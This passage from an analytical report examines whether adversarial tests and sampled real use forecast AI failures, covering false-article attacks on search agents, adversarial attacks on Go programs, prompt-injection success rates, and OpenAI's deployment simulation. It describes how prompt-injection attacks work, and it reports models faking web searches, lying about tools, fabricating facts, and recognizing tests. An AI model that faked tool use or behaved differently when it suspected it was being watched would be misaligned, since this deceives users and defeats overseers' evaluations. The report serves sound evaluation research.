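Two smaller models answered almost no questions correctly in either version. The agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds, but GPT-5 used its tools only 6.6 times per question on average with the false article present and 6.5 times without it. In some runs it read five or six articles about the fine, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

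People who used the same search tool got 98% right normally and 93% with the false article. The check used only 50 questions from one of the four worlds, and Shah and Ozgur offer it only as evidence that the questions were answerable. Participants also saw both versions of each question, so memory may have helped them. Even so, their five-point drop was much smaller than the 47-point drop.

The experiment's two versions differ only in the false article, so the article must have caused the drop. If such an article comes first for a share f of users' questions, it adds about 46.9 × f percentage points to GPT-5's error rate. At one question in 1,000, that is about one extra error per 2,100 questions, which hardly anyone would notice. At one question in 20, it adds 2.3 points to the 34.9% error rate that GPT-5 had in this test without the false article.

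Shah and Ozgur argue, plausibly, that attackers can get a page to the top of the results by gaming the ranking or paying for placement, but they do not estimate f. f is probably much higher for questions where someone profits from a wrong answer, such as whether a food supplement works, than for questions like the boiling point of water. A developer with access to its agents' searches could get a rough estimate by having people check the first result of a few thousand searches.

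The 46.9 points may not carry over to real searches either. The planted article was about exactly the right subject, contradicted the truth, looked credible and came first in the results, whereas a false page on the real web will often lack one of these features. An honest mistake, such as an out-of-date price, does not usually come with a paragraph explaining why the correct price is wrong. On the other hand, real websites copy each other's errors, while in the experiment the false claim usually appeared in one article and the truth in several, which should have made the false claim easier to catch by cross-checking. The researchers tested only the first position in the results and do not claim that a false article lower down does as much harm.

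The models are also old. All six came from OpenAI, which has released several others since the newest of them, GPT-5. A plain prompt told them to be skeptical and compare sources, but they had none of the extra checks that a commercial product might include. The 18.2% is therefore good evidence that this failure was severe in GPT-5 and a reason to test newer agents for it, but not an estimate of how current agents behave.

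### When someone else is searching too

The shop's customers in the previous section sent each kind of message at a fixed rate, but attackers who profit from a failure send the input that causes it as often as they can. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in a hundred million messages can then happen every day.

The game of Go shows how large the difference can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a free Go program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. It wins by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%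 until a move or so before the capture.

Searching more positions only partly protected KataGo. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

KataGo remained superhuman in normal play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. An evaluator who sampled games from those years would have estimated the rate of this failure at about zero, and that estimate would have been accurate for the people playing those games.

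Then the researchers published their games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in over 90% of games without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs with the same method. The search had predicted real losses very well, but only losses to people who knew the method.

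Training KataGo on examples of the trick did not remove the weakness. Its developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. A few months later, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games with a variation on the same trick, even though KataGo was using more computation per move.

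Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences and beat them all.

- **Training on known positions.** The developers had more than doubled this training by the end of 2023, and the original adversary no longer won at all. After further training against the defended program, it won 92% of games.
- **Repeated attack and repair.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained an adversary, trained KataGo to resist it, and started again. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81%. When KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, the last adversary in the series won 42%.
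- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program on another design, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network. Adversaries beat it with the same sort of ring.

Most of the successful attacks were versions of the ring trick, with small differences that a human player would easily handle. Each round of training repaired part of a failure region and left the rest. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo thought for longer, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much computing power. But a program's success against earlier attackers poorly predicted its success against new ones.

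Language models face attackers in real use. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that a model reading it will obey them instead of its user. Developers now test for this and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

Training against an automated attacker seems to have gone better in *GPT-Red* (2026) than in Go. An attacking model and a defending model trained against each other, and the defender's resistance to held-out tests rose almost steadily. But held-out tests are easier for a defender to withstand than a new attacker trained against the finished model, which is what beat the Go programs. The two results therefore aren't directly comparable, though the gains may still be real.

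The published rates vary widely. VentureBeat reported figures from the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and later from the card for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, updated in August. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures for Opus 5.

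| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacker succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
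| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material the model reads | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Anthropic's attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. Its newer models may do better still, since a review of the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says that resistance to hidden instructions improved again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that the November card for those models also covers prompt injection.

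These tests used different attackers and tasks, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies. The setting matters at least as much as the model. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in most cases in one setting and never in another, and an attacker who can choose the setting will choose the first. An average over settings would understate that attacker's chance of success.

Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than the success rate for a single attempt would suggest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 would be 99%. Presumably attacks almost always fail on some test cases and soon succeed on others, so forecasts for many attempts need more than the average rate for one.

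OpenAI's percentages are attack success rates. As TechRepublic points out, they are not the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how many attacks the product faces. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails and web pages a day, and one of them contains an attack as good as those in OpenAI's test. At a 3.77% success rate, one attack succeeds about every 27 days. If attackers then decide the assistant is a worthwhile target and put attacks in one of every 100 items, nearly four succeed each day, even though the model hasn't changed.

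Real attackers may also be less skilled or less interested than testers. KataGo went about three years without any known exploitation, even though anyone could have run a copy at home and practised against it. So a failure found by search is not always urgent just because somebody might attack the system. Its urgency depends on what an attacker would gain, how much practice the system allows, and whether the method is public.

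### Measuring the neighbours

Closeness, a plausible trigger and a possible attacker are all imperfect signs that a failure predicts errors in real use. An evaluator who wants to know what a failure means for users should therefore sample inputs from actual use that share the feature suspected of causing it, run the model on them and count the errors.

In the bakery problem from the first section, a model wrongly used a stray number, the box size of a rival bakery. Suppose a homework service finds that 2% of its real questions contain a stray number. It samples 400 of these, and the model gets 24 wrong, or 6%. On 400 similar questions without a stray number, it gets 8 wrong, or 2%. About one in every 830 of the service's questions (2% × 6%) therefore contains a stray number and gets a wrong answer, and the stray numbers seem to cause about two-thirds of these errors. Because the sample is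 small, the true error rate on questions with stray numbers could be anywhere from about 4% to 9%. If the model had got only 8 wrong in both groups, the results would suggest that the bakery failure predicts little about errors in real use.

Without the comparison group, the service might blame stray numbers for errors the model makes on all long questions.

The width of the neighbourhood is a matter of judgment. If it contains only questions about two rival bakeries, the model may fail on 90% of them, but perhaps one user in a million asks such a question. If it contains every question with a number in it, unrelated questions obscure the failure. Multiplying the error rate by the frequency gives a correct figure for either set, but we learn little about what users experience from the narrow set and little about the failure from the wide one. It makes sense to start with questions close to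 the original and widen the set as long as the error rate stays clearly above that of the comparison group.

The neighbours should come from real use wherever possible, because artificial variations may bring back the problem that Taori and colleagues found. If a model rephrases the bakery question 400 times, the results are near-copies that may all fail for the same reason and may not resemble anything a pupil would type. Without records of real use, as with a new product, the evaluator has to borrow inputs from a similar product or ask likely users to write some.

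Ordinary handling can also change an input in ways that nobody thinks to test. Ford and colleagues had a classifier that got 57% of very noisy pictures right when they tested it directly, but only 10% when the same kind of pictures had been compressed as JPEG files. Nobody had attacked the pictures, and the compression was hard for a person to see. Neighbours should therefore go through the same steps as users' inputs, including compression, copying and pasting, and automatic translation if the product uses it.

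The studies of classifiers contain most of what such a test needs. The video frames that Taori and colleagues used are natural neighbours, but scoring the worst frame shows only whether an error exists nearby. A classifier that fails on one frame in 21 gets the same score for that clip as one that fails on all of them, although a user would notice the difference. Averaging over the frames would give an error rate. Ford and colleagues calculated averages, but for noisy copies of pictures instead of natural neighbours. With one classifier trained on noisy pictures, about 40% of test pictures still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand among their noisy copies. A list of individual failures would not have shown that the errors were spread over a large part of the collection.

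The same approach would provide the data missing from the experiment with false articles. A company could collect real searches in which the first result was wrong, run its current agent on those questions, and compare its accuracy with that on similar questions where the first result was right. This would measure how often the first result is wrong in real use, and how wrong results that users actually encounter, rather than a specially written article, affect the agent's accuracy.

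Sampling from past use works less well against attackers, because they choose the next inputs. For a failure they could exploit, the relevant neighbours are the inputs a capable attacker would try after the latest repair. To find these, the evaluator has to let a new attacker work on the repaired system, as Tseng and colleagues did, and repeat this after every further repair. This gives a success rate for an attacker of a given skill and budget. To estimate the number of breaches from that rate, the evaluator still has to guess how many such attackers there will be and how often they will try.

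## How well have adversarially selected tests forecast behaviour after release?

OpenAI compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). One uses prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them, and the other uses an ordinary sample of real conversations. OpenAI checked both against how several GPT-5 series models behaved after release. The ordinary sample gave better forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the assumption that a new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

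### Replaying real conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and delete everything that follows each message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often GPT-5.4 will show it after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the same grader scores a sample of its real replies, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

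The researchers call this method deployment simulation. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment or help with a crime. Most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as making up the result of a web search. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the real results, although the model had already been out for several weeks.

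The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to that reply. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

### Prompts that had caused trouble before

The rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards and uses when deciding whether to release a model. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 card that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times the rate at which the grader found harassment in replies to real users (63.4 per 100,000).

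Williams and colleagues therefore converted the scores before comparing them with real rates. For each category they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of Challenging Prompts that a model failed, and q is how often it misbehaved in real use. Putting GPT-5.4's score into the fitted formula then gives a forecast. Three points are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns, and the results for sexual content show how such a fit can go wrong.

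| Model | Challenging Prompts failed | Real rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |

The model that did best on the test did worst with users, so the fitted line slopes downwards. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the prompts, so the formula forecast a low rate of 53.9 in real use, but the actual rate was 110.2.

A reversal like this can happen because the test's mix of inputs differs from what users send. With only three models, the downward slope could also be a coincidence.

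### More common or less common?

To make a decision, a developer may only need to know whether a kind of misbehaviour is about to become more common, not its exact rate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts on nine categories of forbidden content across three changes of model, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, which is about the number expected by chance.

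Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in one category, extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied at zero and gave no direction. It is fair to count a tie as a miss, since a developer would have learned nothing from it, but this is a different problem from a test that predicts the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The remaining difference comes from one category, help with violent wrongdoing, in two of the releases.

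In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts were right 9 times and the simulation 8 times. Many of those changes were small enough to be noise, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurately either method forecasts.

These numbers suggest that a test made of old failures gives some information about whether failures in real use will rise or fall, as long as models still fail it sometimes, but is a poor guide to the size of the change. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the test's hate prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, a factor of more than seven, while hateful replies in real use fell by about half.

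A change in the score can also come from the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the pass rate on hate prompts fell from 94.3% to 86.8% with the new model. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

### Forecasting the rates

The table gives the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in the nine categories, along with GPT-5.2's rates. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

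| Category | Actual rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
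| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The simulation was closer than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If a method forecasts a rate p, and the misbehaviour then turns up K times in N replies, its score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

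and a lower score is better. They took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category. If neither method were really better, each difference could just as easily have gone the other way. There are 512 ways to assign a plus or minus sign to nine differences, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real results did. That gives p = 0.0469.

The history of that figure makes it less convincing. The forecasts that the team registered before GPT-5.4's release gave p = 0.135. The team then improved the simulation without looking at the outcomes, and the revised forecasts gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in the conversion of the Challenging Prompts scores. Correcting it made the rival method stronger and raised p to 0.0469. Williams and colleagues say this last result should not count as confirmatory.

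Most of the simulation's advantage also came from three categories: sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. GPT-5.4 had failed none of the Challenging Prompts in the last two. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a failure to every count, and the forecast depended heavily on that adjustment. A count of zero could mean a real rate of one in 10,000 or one in a million.

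### Assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast for a new model is the old model's rate. The simulation scored better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.6567 in a test of whether the simulation was better).

The average depends mostly on the common kinds of misbehaviour. Compared with assuming that the old rate would continue, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts, where a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. GPT-5.2 did this 267.7 times per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 did it 322.3 times, but the simulation forecast 127.2. The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it forecast a rise from 65.0 to 198.2 and the real rate was 206.8.

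Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of those, but in only 3 of the other 9. They argue that large changes matter most to a developer, which is true, but selecting these categories favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them and by less in the rest. A developer also can't tell before release which group a category will fall into.

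For GPT-5.4, the old rates were better forecasts than the converted Challenging Prompts scores. The old rates were closer to the actual rates in five of the nine categories and were never off by more than a factor of about five. The converted scores were off by a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and by more for extremism. A line fitted to ten or twenty past models might forecast better than one fitted to three.

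Two other figures make the simulation look more accurate than these comparisons do. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the rates range from about one to more than 300 per 100,000, so any method that separates common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones will get a high correlation, including one that assumes nothing changes.

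### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled, to 35.2.

An error like this could come from a change in what users ask or from a flaw in the simulation. To separate them, the researchers ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own release instead of GPT-5.2's. The ratio of forecast to reality then splits into two factors:

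forecast / actual = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / actual)

The first factor compares the same model in the same simulation on different conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares the simulation with reality for the same model and period, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can be right by accident if changed traffic doubles it and the simulation halves it.

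The largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the test replies with different software from the one that serves real users. They have since changed this. The finding is encouraging because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will ask in future.

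However, users' requests keep changing. In a typical category, the measured rate varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers think sampling only the most recent conversations may help.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the error from the simulation itself at a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour, based on using GPT-5.5 to replay its own earlier conversations. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much. According to the card, a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI correctly forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the company's monitoring found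 an increase of similar size.

Calculator hacking also shows an advantage of sampling over tests made from old failures. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Researchers later found it by running an automated audit on simulated replies from that model, so they could have caught it before release. Prompts that had caused known kinds of misbehaviour were not designed to find a new kind. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

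### Tests that models can recognize

A model that detects it is being tested may not behave as it does with users. To measure how easily a model can tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of models at work and asked it to classify each one. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

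The traditional tests included coding tasks, a mathematics competition and scenarios designed to tempt a model to deceive. Many were easy to recognise as tests because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one while working, or act differently if it does. The researchers also looked for transcripts in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found this in 1.2% of transcripts from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model that notices a test might behave better than it would in real use, or less carefully because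 it assumes nothing real is at stake.

Test recognition probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts forecast so badly, because the prompts come from real conversations and OpenAI says that tests of this kind don't have the problem. The way OpenAI selected the prompts is a more likely cause. Recognition is a bigger worry for tests that people or programs write from scratch, including most of the searches described earlier.

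Models can suspect a test even when it replays real work. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written that it suspected a test, so stated suspicion doesn't seem to account for Astra's better result, though this check would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

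Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined Astra for the same card. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in about half of the samples. Because the model recognized tests so often and Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

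### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They replayed 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, only modestly better than chance.

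Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories involving tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools. This makes sense, since two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

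Sheahan and Carroll also found a result more favourable to adversarial tests. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, puts models into invented situations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved on WildChat, a sample of ordinary chats, and the order matched a published Petri ranking in 53 of 55 pairs of models.

They suggest that models which behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well under pressure, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, rather than the rare dangerous behaviour it was built to find. They don't know which is right. The two sets of scores also followed similar trends over time, so part of the agreement may reflect differences between older and newer models. They had no real usage data from other companies to check either ranking against.

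### How much of the case against adversarial tests holds up

All the evidence on real rates comes from one company, which was comparing its new method with its own older one. Only nine categories allow a direct comparison with Challenging Prompts. The "real" rates come from an automated grader that also scored the simulations. If it misses a subtle kind of deception in both places, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too low, and the forecast will still look accurate.

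The sample of real use also leaves out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, users of OpenAI's coding agent, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who has not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A forecast that works for the remaining chats may not work for an agent that runs for hours with access to a company's files.

The study also tested only one kind of adversarial selection. Challenging Prompts are a fixed list of old failures that nobody adapts to the new model, so the results don't show how well failures found by a fresh search or a determined attacker would forecast behaviour after release. The study does show that a developer should not treat the failure rate on a list of hard prompts as the rate in use, or use a handful of past models to convert one into the other.

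OpenAI calls the simulation "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial tests. Replayed conversations contain few of the attacks that people will invent later, and they can't show how users will behave once a model has a new tool. Challenging Prompts can still show whether a new model repeats its predecessors' mistakes.

Like any sample of ordinary use, the simulation also misses almost all rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At a hundred million conversations a day, a failure that occurs in one of every ten million would still happen about ten times daily. An adversarial search might find the same failure in an afternoon, but the evaluator would need another way to estimate how rare it is.

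## How can tests estimate failures too rare to observe?

Evaluators can estimate the rate of a failure too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary use in two ways. They can make the failure more common in the test and then correct for the increase, or they can measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate. Both methods rely on assumptions in place of the missing observations.

Ordinary sampling takes a very large number of tests to measure rare failures. A run of 1,000 tests without an error can't establish whether a model is right 99.9% or 99.999% of the time. The less reliable model makes a hundred times as many errors but still has a 37% chance of such a run. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating rates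 this low precisely by ordinary sampling takes a prohibitive number of queries.

### Correcting for a slanted test

Suppose that questions about mixing medicines make up one in 100,000 of the inputs users send. An evaluator makes them half of a test of 1,000 inputs and fills the other half with ordinary messages. The model fails 40 times, always on a question about medicines, so the hit rate is 4%. But these questions were 50,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure should count as only 1/50,000 of a failure, or 2 × 10⁻⁵:

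0.04 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 8 × 10⁻⁷

A model that fails on 8 in 10 million inputs will fail 80 times a day if users send 100 million inputs a day. Evaluators can estimate such a low rate with a method called importance sampling. Let Q(t) be the probability that a user sends input t, and R(t) the probability that a test uses it. The evaluator runs N tests, adds up Q(t)/R(t) for every test the model fails, and divides the sum by N. On average, the result equals the true failure rate, as long as R(t) is above zero for every input that users send and the model fails on.

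If the evaluator has the real frequency wrong, the estimate is wrong by the same factor. If one input in 10,000 were a medicine question, rather than one in 100,000, there would be 800 failures a day rather than 80. To measure the frequency to within about 20%, the evaluator would need to find around 100 examples, which means sorting through ten million real inputs if the frequency is one in 100,000. A program can do the sorting without running the model on those inputs.

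The other mistake is to leave out a context in which the model fails. In the earlier example of a shop's customer-service model, nearly all the wrong answers customers got were about gift returns, which the testers almost never asked about. However they reweighted their 50 unusual cases, they would not have discovered this.

Even a context included in the test can be sampled too thinly to reveal rare failures. The 500 ordinary messages produced no failures, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% on ordinary messages, 7,500 times the estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁷. If one of them had produced a failure, the estimate would have risen to 0.002. So 80 a day is a reasonable estimate for questions about medicines, but we can infer very little from it about the model's total failure rate.

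### Crash rates from hostile traffic

Importance sampling works best where someone has measured ordinary use in detail, as researchers have done for driving. Drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles on average. Test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and perhaps hundreds of billions, to show that an autonomous car is as safe as these drivers.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built a traffic simulator from large collections of recorded driving. Ten times a second, the simulator calculates how likely each surrounding car is to brake, speed up or change lanes. A neural network then sets how often the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in front of the car under test, while the other cars keep driving normally.

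The simulator has the probability of each manoeuvre both in normal traffic and under the network, so it can weight every crash by dividing the first by the second. If a driver would normally cut in once in 10,000 opportunities and the network makes it happen once in ten, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. When a drive contains several altered moments, the simulator multiplies their ratios.

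On a simulated two-lane highway, the hostile traffic caused a crash in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of 400-metre drives, about 20,000 times the rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in simulated normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rates from the hostile traffic matched those from normal traffic, overall and for each type of crash. The method took about 91,000 drives to reach a set level of precision, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. For full trips of 25 km, the reduction was smaller, a factor of about 940.

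In an early version of the training, the network learned only from traffic it was controlling itself. It caused more and more crashes, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. A network that never makes a certain manoeuvre can't learn that the manoeuvre causes crashes. Training can even reward it for avoiding crashes that would make its estimate less stable. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made a hostile move 1% of the time.

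The normal rate in this comparison also came from the simulator, so the match shows that the weighting works, but the estimate is only as realistic as the simulated traffic. The simulation covers other vehicles and road layouts but not weather. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and needed only 156 drives on one and 117 on the other. Those tests used a simplified traffic model to save effort, so their results are less useful for estimating real crash rates.

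### Made-up inputs for small language models

Nobody can calculate how likely a user is to type a particular message. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) avoided this problem by building inputs from randomly chosen tokens, such as English words or fragments of computer code, and setting each token's probability themselves. They then estimated how often a small model would pick a particular token as the most likely continuation.

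Running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs showed how often it picked each token. The test used tokens that the model picked between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs, and each estimation method had a budget of 65,536 runs. Plain sampling would usually miss such a token within that budget.

One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them. The other group, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, did not need to find such an input. These methods fitted a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model just before the output, then calculated how often numbers from that distribution would make the model pick the token. The main version split each run's numbers into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,536 runs into more than four billion artificial ones.

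Both approaches beat plain sampling, and reweighting was generally more accurate. But when the search finds no input that produces the token, reweighting gives an estimate of zero. Recombination avoids this problem by assuming that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that recombination tends to overestimate rare events. They proposed a method that approaches the event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages, each reached by a tenth of the cases that reached the previous one. This method was less biased. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, it beat recombination on two of three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates were treated as much worse, recombination could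 do better because its errors were usually overestimates.

The scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used already penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. A real evaluator doesn't have the true probabilities, which is why Parulekar and Liu designed a rule that stays finite at zero.

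The models in these studies had at most four layers, so the accuracy figures don't apply to modern systems. Zero estimates are still a problem for modern systems, because any method that reweights the failures it finds will estimate a failure rate of zero when it finds none.

### Rare replies to a known question

The probability of a user's message is unknown, but a language model can calculate the probability of any reply it might give. This makes reweighting much easier for rare replies to a fixed question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used reweighting to estimate how often safety-trained models give harmful replies.

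The researchers first showed that checking one reply per question can miss many questions that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each question, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

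Sampling 10,000 replies to every question is slow, so the researchers made an unsafe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference to its activity while it was writing. The altered model gave harmful replies far more often. If the altered model writes a particular harmful reply once in 50 attempts, and the original would write it once in 500,000, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful reply from the original.

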